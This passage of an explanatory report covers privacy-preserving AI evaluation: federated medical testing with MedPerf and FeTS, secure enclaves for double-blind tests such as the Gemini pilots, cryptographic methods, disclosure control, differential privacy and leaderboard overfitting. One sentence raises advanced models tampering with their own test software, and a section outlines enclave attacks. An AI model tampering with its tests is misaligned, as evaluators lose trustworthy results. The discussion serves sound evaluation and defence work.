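- The model owners submit the models.
- The platform provider runs a central server that keeps track of who has run what.

The committee first defines the medical task, which patients to include, how to label them and how to measure success. It then supplies three containers: one to prepare data, one with an example model and one to calculate scores.

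Each hospital downloads the first container and runs it on its own records. The container converts the data to a common format, looks for corrupted or abnormal files and calculates summary statistics. If the hospital agrees, the statistics go to the central server to register the dataset, while the data stay at the hospital. The committee then decides whether to accept the dataset.

Model owners wrap their models in containers of the same design. A model has to pass a compatibility test and get the committee's approval before it can join.

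To run the test, software at the hospital downloads each model and verifies that it is the registered one. Someone at the hospital approves the model as safe to run. The model makes its predictions, and the third container compares them with the hospital's labels. The hospital then looks at the scores and decides whether to upload them. The server combines the uploaded scores and shares them under the committee's rules.

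The containers don't need an internet connection while they run, which makes it easier to establish exactly what leaves the hospital. Karargyris and colleagues argue that testing models this way is much safer for patients than federated training, in which hospitals repeatedly send out updates to a model's weights. A set of scores usually contains orders of magnitude less information than such an update, although scores can still reveal something about the data, as a later section explains.

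MedPerf should also reduce paperwork. Hospitals that share data normally need a legal agreement, which can take several months to negotiate. If every hospital uses the same software with the same safeguards, they can start from a standard contract. MLCommons says researchers can evaluate several models "in hours instead of months". That may be true once everything is in place, but the largest published trial took a lot of work to set up.

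### Brain tumours at 32 sites

That trial was the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge of 2022. Its models outline brain tumours on MRI scans, which helps doctors plan treatment and track the disease. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents, with 2,625 test cases. Only five of the models were new entries. The other 36 came from an earlier competition, and several beat all the new ones.

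The researchers measured success with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their sizes. If the model and the expert each mark 100 small cubes of tissue as tumour, and 80 of these are the same, the score is 2 × 80 / 200 = 0.8. Two experts who outline the same tumour typically score about 0.83 when compared with each other.

Most models did well at most sites, and the best one had a median score above 0.9 at most of them. But scores were clearly lower at several institutions, including those numbered 10, 11, 16 and 30. The leading models performed similarly at any given site, while the differences between sites were much larger. Which of the top models a hospital buys may therefore matter less than whether any of them works on its own patients.

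The models also made serious errors on some scans, even from hospitals that had contributed to the training data. For example, the best model mistook signs of a different disease for swelling around a tumour, and missed a small tumour region separate from the main one.

Average scores can hide individual failures. Suppose a model scores 0.95 on 90 scans and 0.2 on the other 10. Its average is 0.875, which is better than typical agreement between experts, yet it has failed on one patient in ten. An evaluator who wants a failure rate has to set a failure threshold before the test and ask every site to count the cases that score below it.

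Setting up the software took several weeks. The organisers tried it at a few sites first, then tested the setup at every site with a known model. Problems still came up because hospitals have different computers and security rules, and the organisers solved them through emails, log files and video calls. Some hospitals didn't allow Docker, the most common container software, so the organisers converted the containers to another format. Computing time was a smaller problem. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a single graphics processor.

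Five institutions could run only some of the models, mostly because older entries were incompatible with their graphics processors. The organisers left four institutions out of the ranking for this reason. Such gaps can bias a result. If hospitals with older equipment also have older scanners, the sites most likely to drop out are those where models would fail most.

The labels were another weak point. After the challenge, 16 institutions were able to share scans and expert outlines from 1,201 patients. One of the organisers checked them for serious mistakes and found 125 cases (10.4%). Some outlines were empty or extremely rough, and in 43 cases the expert had marked bright blood as active tumour.

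Removing the faulty cases hardly changed the results, but Zenk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training data contain the same mistakes. A model that has learned to mark blood as tumour will match the labels of an expert who does the same, so the test will score its error as correct.

The labels add to this concern because, to save time, specialists at the hospitals made them by correcting outlines drawn by three existing models. Those models were trained on the same public collection of scans as the models under test. If specialists left a plausible but wrong outline in place, it would have made the tested models look better than they were. The paper doesn't measure how often this happened.

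A successor study, FeTS 2.0, had signed up 51 institutions by August 2024. According to MLCommons, preparing the data is still a major bottleneck, and the experts who label scans at different hospitals vary in experience. MLCommons is considering remedies such as using models to check the labels or having a central group of experts label all the scans remotely. Central labelling would make the sites more comparable, but it would also give outsiders access to the scans.

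### Combining the results from several sites

When the scores come back, the evaluator has to combine them, and the method can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that three hospitals test the same model:

| Hospital | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| B | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| C | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The pooled rate is the total number of failures divided by the total number of cases tested, 40 / 1,600 = 2.5%. It depends mostly on the results from Hospital A, which supplied most of the cases.

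The mean of the three hospitals' rates is (1% + 2% + 20%) / 3 ≈ 7.7%. It describes how badly the model does at a typical hospital, whatever its size. This is the more useful figure for predicting how the model will do at a hospital that wasn't in the test, provided that the tested hospitals resemble it. With only three hospitals, though, the estimate is very rough. The FeTS ranking took a similar approach, giving every institution equal weight so that the largest ones wouldn't decide the winner.

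The worst rate, 20%, shows how badly the model can do at a single site. It should matter most to hospital C and to a regulator deciding whether the model is safe to sell everywhere.

None of the three necessarily gives the failure rate for patients in general. The number of cases a hospital contributes depends on its staff and equipment as well as how many patients it treats. If A and B each treat 40% of the relevant patients and C treats 20%, the rate for the whole population is 0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.2%, twice the pooled rate. To calculate it, the evaluator needs to know how many patients each hospital treats, which can't be worked out from the test scores.

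The worst rate can also mislead when there are many small sites. If a model's true failure rate is 5% at each of 32 hospitals, and each hospital tests 20 cases, there is about a 92% chance that at least one hospital will see three or more failures, which is a rate of at least 15%. The evaluator could easily mistake this bad luck for a problem at that hospital. In the example above, chance is a poor explanation for hospital C's result, because 20 failures in 100 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%, far above the rates at A and B.

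All these calculations require the numbers of cases and failures at each hospital. If hospitals send only percentages, the evaluator can't pool them or tell how uncertain they are. Other measures are harder to combine. An AUC for all patients, for instance, depends on how patients at one hospital score relative to patients at another, so the evaluator can't work it out from each hospital's own AUC.

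### Is it enough to return only the scores?

For protecting patients, returning only scores is a good solution. For understanding a model's failures, it is often not enough.

The FeTS organisers wanted to know why models failed on some scans, but they could examine the failures only in the part of the test data that they held centrally. For the scans that stayed in hospitals, they had numerical results but little information about the patients or the equipment. Hsu and colleagues had UCLA's patient information as well as the images, so they could discover that performance was poor for women with a history of breast cancer and suggest surgical scars as a reason.

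Model owners have the same difficulty. ROC (2024), a face recognition company, complained in a presentation that it is "unclear what errors currently remain" in NIST's hidden tests. On some of these tests, the best algorithms now make so few mistakes that faulty photos could account for many of them. ROC suggested that NIST study the remaining errors and share its findings with developers.

An evaluator can learn more about a model's failures by planning for more detailed results. The scoring program could report failures by age, scanner type and earlier treatment, as NIST does for demographic groups. A doctor at each hospital could also read the failures and sort them into categories the evaluator has defined. Both options depend on guessing the important categories in advance. For example, the mammography problem would have stayed hidden if nobody had thought to ask about earlier breast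 cancer.

The evaluator also has to trust labels that it can't see. Zenk and colleagues found a partial check. They ranked the test scans by how well the winning model from the earlier competition agreed with the expert, and the fifth with the least agreement contained 54% of the serious labelling mistakes. A hospital could therefore review those scans first, then a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes that the model and the expert share.

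Hospitals also see the scores before they decide whether to upload them. This protects patients, but it would let a hospital quietly withhold an embarrassing result, for example about a model it already uses. The committee could reduce this risk by publishing a list of planned tests beforehand and reporting which results never arrived and why.

The model owner also takes a risk, because every site receives a copy of the model, so a test at 32 sites creates 32 places from which it could leak. This was no obstacle for the winning mammography models, whose software was going to be public anyway, but it would be for a valuable commercial product. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge the problem. When they wrote, MedPerf relied mainly on contracts that forbade hospitals from reverse-engineering models, and its developers planned to add technical protection, possibly including secure enclaves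 (see the next section).

None of the tests described above involved a language model, so they offer little evidence of how well federated evaluation would work for chatbots. Karargyris and colleagues mention language models only as a possible use. Large ones need far more powerful computers than the FeTS models, which some hospitals already struggled to run. Their answers are also harder to score, because a program can compare two outlines of a tumour, but judging a written answer to a patient's question takes a doctor or another model. If each hospital uses its own doctors, one hospital may report a higher failure rate only because its doctors are stricter.

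For models available only through an API, Karargyris and colleagues propose a container that passes each case to the API and collects the answer. They point out that some cloud services guarantee compliance with health privacy laws. That may satisfy a hospital's lawyers, but the hospital would still be sending its data to the model.

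## Can the test and the model both stay secret?

Sending a model to the evaluator exposes its weights, and sending prompts through the model owner's API exposes the test. A double-blind evaluation hides the weights from the evaluator and the test items from the model owner. So far, the most practical way to run one is to put the model and the test in a secure enclave.

### How an enclave works

A cloud company can normally read whatever its customers' programs hold in memory. It could also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back invented results. Chip makers design enclaves to prevent both. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists three properties of an enclave. Nothing outside the enclave can read its memory, including the kernel (the core of the operating system). Debugging tools, which can watch or alter a running program, don't work inside it.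 The enclave can also produce a signed proof that it is running the expected code.

All of this depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. From these the chip derives a private key for signing statements and a matching public key for checking the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates that vouch for each public key. In the scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, an evaluator's test then reaches the enclave in five steps:

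1. Memory encryption: when the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
2. Measurement: the machine calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. Each layer measures the next one before handing over control, so the chain runs from the firmware up to the program that carries out the test.
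3. Attestation: the chip signs the hashes. The signed statement also contains a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the enclave.
4. Reproducible builds: a hash on its own shows that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software, but not which one. The developers therefore publish the source code and a way of building it that always produces an identical program. The evaluator, or someone they trust, rebuilds the software and works out what the hashes should be.
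5. Release: the evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes. They also check that the statement includes a random number they have just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. If everything matches, they encrypt the test so that only this enclave can read it, and send it.

The evaluator can't check the lowest layers of software this way. These layers, inside the processor itself, are closed source, so the evaluator has to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since the same manufacturer vouches for the signatures. They add that these layers are identical for every customer, so a cloud operator can't tamper with them to target one evaluator.

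### Protecting two users from each other

These steps protect one customer from the cloud operator. A double-blind evaluation puts two customers in the same enclave, so each also needs protection from the other's program. If the model owner's code could open an internet connection, it could send out every test prompt, even though the chip encrypts the memory.

Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could run a short open-source program in an enclave that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program, check the attestation and then send in their numbers. This works because the program is public and only the numbers are secret.

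In an AI evaluation, the code may contain trade secrets too, both the model owner's inference code, which runs the model, and the evaluator's grading code. Each side would then have to approve a program it can't fully read.

The proposed solution is a list of permitted functions. A language model's inference code is mostly basic operations, such as adding or multiplying grids of numbers, which open-source libraries like PyTorch provide. These operations can't send data anywhere. The model owner can therefore hide the secret parts of its code, while a tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden parts use only functions on the list. The evaluator reads the rest and can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

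OpenMined's PySyft software collects the code from both sides and runs it only after both have approved it. The two sides also choose in advance who will receive the result. One side has to launch the enclave and pay for it, which lets that side switch the enclave off but gives it no other privilege.

The list restricts where data can go, but it can't show that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses.

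### The Gemini pilots

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried an early version of this arrangement. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published years before, and the test was a five-row sample of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked revealing a secret. The trial gave the developers feedback on what the system still needed before anyone could trust it with real secrets, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

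The pilots that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 did involve real secrets. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight commercial model whose weights Google keeps private. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran one test, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts.

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, says AILuminate has over 24,000 prompts in twelve categories. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The people who supplied the prompts had signed non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even within the working groups that designed the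 benchmark.

The test ran on a single machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) that both support enclaves. The machine took in Google's weights and AVERI's encrypted prompts and returned encrypted answers. AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them, whereas MLCommons normally uses a group of AI models for grading. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

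AVERI could therefore read every failure in full, which evaluators rarely can when a test runs inside a hospital. But Google, which owns the model, can't check the grading, and it can't fix a particular failure unless AVERI reveals something about the prompt that caused it.

Neither Trask and colleagues nor Isaac and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's announcement, report the number of prompts or the violation rate (the share of answers that broke the benchmark's rules). The pilots are good evidence that two organisations can run a test this way with real secrets, but these accounts don't show how safe the model is. Comparing the model's failure rates on the reserve prompts and on comparable published ones would be especially useful, because it would show how much contamination inflates safety scores.

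Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the protection. Gemini's inference code relied on some proprietary Google functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have been too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code or check all of it against a list. The team told AVERI, which accepted this. Google also publishes the source code and expected hashes of the operating system that ran in the enclave, but outsiders can't build an identical copy because the process needs private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

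These gaps matter more in combination. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to conspire to break it. In this pilot, the cloud operator belonged to the same company as the model owner, which was not supposed to see the test, and that company also vouched for the enclave. The pilot probably protected well against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log and later in training data, but its protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the prompts was weaker.

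The evaluator could probably fix some of these problems by renting the enclave from a different cloud company, or by using software that requires less trust in the operator. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system for running language models on the same kinds of Intel and Nvidia chips, with roots of trust that users can verify separately and a tamper-proof log of the software. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its checks added less than 10% to the GPU's processing time for each request, not counting the overhead of the enclave itself.

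Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the primary bottleneck; computing was not the main expense in the Gemini pilots. They hope that checking an enclave will one day be as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. Until then, evaluators will find it hard to test every new version of a model.

They also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of advanced models that might tamper with their own test software, because the hash would no longer match and the test would stop. But in the process they describe, the machine measures each layer when it loads. It would have to keep measuring to catch tampering partway through a test.

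### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken enclave protections several times. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites three kinds of attack. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from indirect signs, such as patterns in the encrypted memory. In an active attack, the attacker interferes with the enclave while it runs, for instance by sending it malicious interrupts. In a memory aliasing attack, the attacker makes the processor treat two addresses as different when they lead to the same place in memory.

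Some attacks require physical access to the machine. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could do even more damage than one who read its memory, because they could forge attestations. An evaluator could then run every check correctly and still send the test to an unprotected computer.

Chip makers have fixed some of these weaknesses with firmware updates. Their general response to physical attacks has been that they don't promise protection against someone who can tamper with the machine. That is reasonable for most customers, who rent space in a guarded data centre whose operator has little reason to attack them, but it is less reassuring when the company under test owns the data centre. Updates help only if evaluators insist on them, which they can do because an attestation includes the chip's firmware version.

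### Proving that users get the tested model

Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves to tackle the problem of a model owner who submits one version for testing and sells another. Their protocol has three stages:

1. If the full model is too large for the enclave, the enclave compresses it. It then publishes an attestation that links the hash of the compressed model to the hash of the original.
2. The model owner loads the model, and the auditor loads the test questions and the code that runs them. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.
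3. When a customer later sends a prompt, the model answers from inside an enclave. The answer comes with an attestation that it was produced by the model with that test result.

Anyone can look up the score and the hash of the test, but not the test itself. Someone therefore has to vouch for the questions, so in this design the auditor agrees on them with a regulator beforehand. The third stage makes it hard to swap models, but only if the company agrees to serve its customers from enclaves.

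The prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU, with a compressed Llama model of 8 billion parameters. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks and compared the cost with that of ordinary computers:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Similar processor without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
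| GPU without enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues say the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the processor without the enclave. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU, and newer hardware has largely removed that difference. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested Nvidia's B200 GPUs with and without enclave protection and found that the protection slowed a language model by only a low single-digit percentage if the system was set up correctly.

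Compressing a model may change how often it fails. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although the uncompressed run also allowed longer inputs. On a test of 500 toxic prompts, the compressed model produced toxic output 2.4% of the time and the uncompressed one 2.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.4% rate is roughly 1% to 4%, so the true rates could differ by more than these results suggest. The attestation proves that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but it doesn't prove that they fail equally often, so an evaluator who wants the uncompressed model's failure rate should test that model directly.

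Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely but puts the secrets at greater risk, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

### Medical models

MedPerf, the platform for testing medical AI at many hospitals, normally sends each hospital a copy of the model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to run in Confidential Space, the Google enclave service that the Gemini pilots used. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that neither the participants nor Google can view the patient data or the model's code during a test. The service releases patient data to a program only after receiving proof that approved code is running on the right hardware.

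Researchers on the international brain tumour study already use it. Validation has again shown large differences between sites, with one model 95% accurate at one institution and 63% accurate at another.

This removes the main objection that the owner of a valuable model would have to federated evaluation. But the encrypted patient data now have to go to a machine in Google's cloud. In the ordinary version of MedPerf, the data never leave the hospital, which is easier to explain to patients and privacy lawyers. The choice between the two versions depends on whether the hospital or the model owner has more to lose.

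### Looking inside the model

Some evaluators want to study a model's internal workings as well as its output. Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has designed a system that would let an outsider do this without receiving the model's weights. The evaluator could record the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, called activations, or alter them to see how its behaviour changes. They could also see which of the model's specialised parts handled each piece of text, and how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the answer.

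Pour Demain tested the idea on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post on the blog of Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves. Enclave protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when the evaluators recorded its activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute.

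The larger slowdown comes from the traffic between the computer's main processor and its GPUs. The GPUs run at almost full speed in an enclave, but the machine has to encrypt all of this traffic. Generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes hundreds of operations. Normally the software records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. The inspection tool can't copy anything out during a replay, so it turns the recording off, and the processor has to send every instruction separately.

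McCann-Sayles and Verma confirmed this explanation by turning the recording off without using the tool. These times apparently come from a second model:

| Set-up | Without enclave protection | With enclave protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no inspection tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, with inspection tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

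The percentages make inspection look faster than it is. Inspection takes about 3.5 times as long as ordinary use without an enclave and almost 5 times as long with one, so the enclave adds less time than the inspection itself. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that the tool could be faster if it turned the recording off only for the layers under study.

The speed test doesn't show how much information an evaluator should be allowed to take out of the enclave. A score reveals very little about a model's weights, but a large collection of activations could reveal details of the model's design or help someone imitate it. Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. A company deciding whether to allow such a test will probably care more about how well those controls work than about a slowdown of a third.

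### Cryptography without special hardware

Two organisations can also compute a joint result without trusting a chip maker. In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking pieces and gives some of them to the other. Suppose one pixel of a hospital's X-ray has the value 7. The hospital could split it into 12 and −5, keep the 12 and send the −5 to the model owner, who can't work out the pixel from that piece alone. (Real systems draw the pieces from a fixed range so that each one is completely random.) The two sides can add secret numbers by each adding up its own pieces, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a neural network needs an enormous number of multiplications.

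Soin, Bhatu and colleagues, in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, tried this with DenseNet-121, a common model for diagnosing chest X-rays. They ran it with and without the protection on 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India, and found no significant difference in AUC for any diagnosis. This suggests that the protection doesn't distort the results for a model of this size, but DenseNet-121 has only about 8 million parameters, while GLM-5.1 has over 90,000 times as many.

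The evaluation takes much less computation if the cryptography covers only the last step. *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025), by xD, a team at the US Census Bureau, describes the team's system for checking whether a model is less accurate for some demographic groups when the organisation testing it doesn't know which group anyone belongs to. One agency runs the model normally and marks each person's result as 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. The Census Bureau has a list of people in one group. Google's Private Join and Compute protocol then finds the number of people who appear in both datasets, N, and the sum of their marks, K, without revealing who they are. The model's accuracy for the group is K / N. If 350 people appear in both datasets and the model was right about 301 of them, its accuracy is 86%.

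The model's size doesn't matter here, because the model has finished running before the protocol starts. The agency must already have the test cases, so the method hides people's demographic details from the agency but can't hide the test from it. xD has demonstrated the method only on public data.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A model owner could use one to prove that a score came from a particular set of weights while keeping the weights private. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as "orders of magnitude slower" than theirs. It also doesn't keep the test secret from the model owner, who has to run the model on the test questions to produce the proof.

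## How much can be reported without exposing the test data?

Research environments and enclaves protect private data during a test, but the results released afterward can still give away part of it. A small count can point to one person, and two counts that differ by one person can reveal that person's record. A long series of scores can help a developer fit a model to a hidden test without ever seeing the questions.

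### Small counts and output checking

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model missed a tumour in a man under 30 at a small hospital. If only one man that young was scanned there, anyone who knows who he is can tell that he had a tumour. Reported failures often reveal a diagnosis in this way, because a model can only miss a tumour in a patient who has one.

The usual safeguard is output checking, in which staff review files before they leave a research environment. The most common rule is a minimum size for any group reported on. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) says three is the only minimum with a clear statistical justification, because in a group of two, each member can subtract their own value from the total and learn the other's. Most organisations choose five or ten to leave a margin for error, but *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie,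 2022) calls the right threshold an unsolved problem.

UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* bars researchers from exporting any count below ten, including zero, or any percentage that refers to fewer than ten people. If a reader could work out a hidden number from the totals, the researcher has to hide other numbers as well.

Charts need the same care. *Before the Pandemic and Generative AI* (2026), a study of student records, includes a flow diagram in which the width of each ribbon shows a number of students. Before release, a program measures every ribbon and checks that it represents at least ten students. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) presents a tool that checks tables for small counts and for totals that come mostly from one or two people. A human checker then decides whether the table can be released.

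### How suppression can hide the worst failures

Suppose a model fails on 12 of 2,000 patients, and the evaluator wants to report patients with a rare disease separately:

| Patients | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rare disease | 1,950 | 9 | 0.46% |
| With the rare disease | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| All | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% |

Under UK LLC's rule, the evaluator can export only the bottom row. A reader sees a failure rate of 0.6% and cannot tell that the model fails 13 times as often in one group as in the other. Even if the larger group had 40 failures, the evaluator would have to withhold either that number or the total, because subtracting one from the other would reveal the smaller group's 3 failures.

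The rule also means that an evaluator who sees no failures in 300 cases can report only "fewer than 10", so readers can't rule out as many as nine failures (3%).

Merging the rare disease with a more common one would satisfy the rule but make the problem harder to see. Testing more patients would be better, but at a failure rate of 6%, the hospital would need about 170 patients to expect ten failures, and it may not have that many.

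The evaluator can also ask for an exception. According to *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, all the major British research environments in social science and public health outside Northern Ireland let checkers use their judgement. The researcher has to show that the output is important, that the request is exceptional and that nobody could be identified from the output. A very high failure rate in one group surely counts as important. Ritchie advises checkers to assess the risk of identification by looking for a plausible chain of events that would identify someone, since nobody can prove that identification is impossible.

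The evaluator could also export the result of a statistical test instead of the counts. Checkers usually judge a test by how much data is behind it, so they might allow the evaluator to report that the two groups' failure rates differ (p < 0.01). The evaluator should round the p-value, because a reader who knows the group sizes and the total number of failures could use an exact one to work out how many failures each group had.

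### Comparing two results

Statistics based on large counts can also expose a single record. Ritchie gives the example of a village where 16 people earn £49,125 on average. A researcher leaves out the highest earner and reports an average of £32,400 for the other 15. Multiplying each average by the number of people and subtracting shows that the omitted person earned £300,000.

The same thing could happen in a safety evaluation. If an evaluator reports 12 failures in 2,000 patients, and then 11 in 1,999 after one patient withdraws, anyone who knows who withdrew can tell that the model failed on that patient. A minimum count of ten doesn't help, because both failure counts are above ten.

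Ritchie says there is little evidence on how often this happens in research, where teams tend to divide the data differently. The danger is probably greater for an evaluator who publishes regular updates on the same patients, since the updates are easy to compare.

A data holder can make comparisons harder. The medical network in *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) enforces a waiting time between queries, excludes sites with too few matching patients, rounds the total and logs who asked. Rounding alone isn't reliable. Rounding to the nearest ten hides the difference between 12 and 11, since both become 10, but not the difference between 15 and 14, which become 20 and 10. Adding random noise can also fail, because someone who gets fresh noise each time they repeat a query can average it away. Ritchie describes a remedy that gives each record a fixed random number, so the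 same group of records always gets the same noise.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. A method M for producing results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

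P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. Including a person's record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and at most 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1.

The standard way to achieve this for a count is the Laplace mechanism. One record changes the count by at most 1, so the data holder adds a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides, with a standard deviation of √2/ε. Any given output is at most e^ε times as likely when the true count is 12 as when it is 11, and vice versa.

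At ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 cases. To get the effect on the failure rate, divide by the number of cases, which the example treats as public. The other source of uncertainty is sampling error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n the number of cases:

| Result | Failure rate | Privacy noise | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 failures in 2,000 cases | 0.6% | 0.07 points | 0.17 points |
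| 3 failures in 50 cases | 6% | 2.8 points | 3.4 points |

The noise hardly matters in the large test, but in the small one it raises the total error from 3.4 to 4.4 percentage points, the same error as a test on only 29 patients without noise. Even so, the published count has a 95% chance of being within 3 of the true one. A rough figure for the worst group is more useful than the blank cell that suppression would leave.

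The main difficulty is publishing many results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the privacy parameters of successive results add up. A data holder therefore usually sets a total, called a privacy budget. If 20 results share a budget of 1 equally, each gets ε = 0.05, and the noise has a standard deviation of 28 cases. In a test of 2,000 patients, that is 1.4 percentage points, more than twice the failure rate. In a group of 50, it is 57 points, which makes the result meaningless.

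Counts for several groups use no more of the budget than a single count if the groups don't overlap. A table of failures by age meets this condition because each patient belongs to only one age band. An evaluator should therefore decide on a few such tables before the test. If one patient can contribute several cases, the noise has to be large enough to hide all of that patient's cases.

Ritchie warns that differential privacy can produce absurd results for rare events, so the reported number of failures in a safety test may well be negative. He also doubts that users understand the privacy budget well. NIST published guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy in 2025, because a lack of standards can make the method hard to use effectively.

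### Learning a hidden test from its scores

Developers often submit a model, look at the score, change the model and submit it again. Some changes raise the score because they improve the model, and others only because they happen to suit the test items. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score will gradually fit the model to the test.

Dwork and colleagues used random data to demonstrate the problem. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. They then selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a model. It scored over 63% on the test set, which they had also used to choose the attributes, but about 50% on fresh data.

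Deliberate attacks can reveal much more. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) inferred all 512 hidden labels in a cancer-screening competition from fewer than 100 scores, despite a limit of five submissions a day.

The Ladder, a method from Blum and Hardt (2015), reduces the leak by reporting only clear improvements. The organiser keeps each team's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the team receives the new score, rounded. Otherwise the team sees its old score again and learns only that the change didn't help enough. Under attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can make it ten times as large. For the same increase, the upper limit on the Ladder's error grows by only about a quarter.

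Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. The rankings barely changed, which shows that the method doesn't spoil an honest contest. This is weaker evidence that the method prevents overfitting, because there was little overfitting in that contest. However, a team can still exploit the best score when the Ladder releases it, according to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016). A participant with many accounts also gets more information, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

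The Ladder has a more basic drawback for safety tests. If a new version of a model does worse than the last one, the Ladder returns the old, better score. That is fine for a competition, where only each team's best model matters, but a safety evaluator also needs to report the decline.

Dwork and colleagues' own solution, the reusable holdout, works differently. The developer has a training set, and the organiser keeps a separate "holdout" set from the same population:

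1. The developer submits a model, and the organiser's program scores it on both sets.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that it is about right.
3. If they are far apart, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The organiser also adds noise to the threshold for "close". Because most answers reveal very little about the holdout set, the program can answer an enormous number of questions as long as few of them draw on the budget. In the experiment with random data, it prevented the false 63% result. But the threshold was 4 percentage points, so the reported accuracy could be wrong by that much. That error is acceptable for choosing between models but too large for measuring a failure rate of 0.6%. An evaluator could use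 the program to check whether scores on a public test still match those on a hidden one.

### Limits, split tests and retired items

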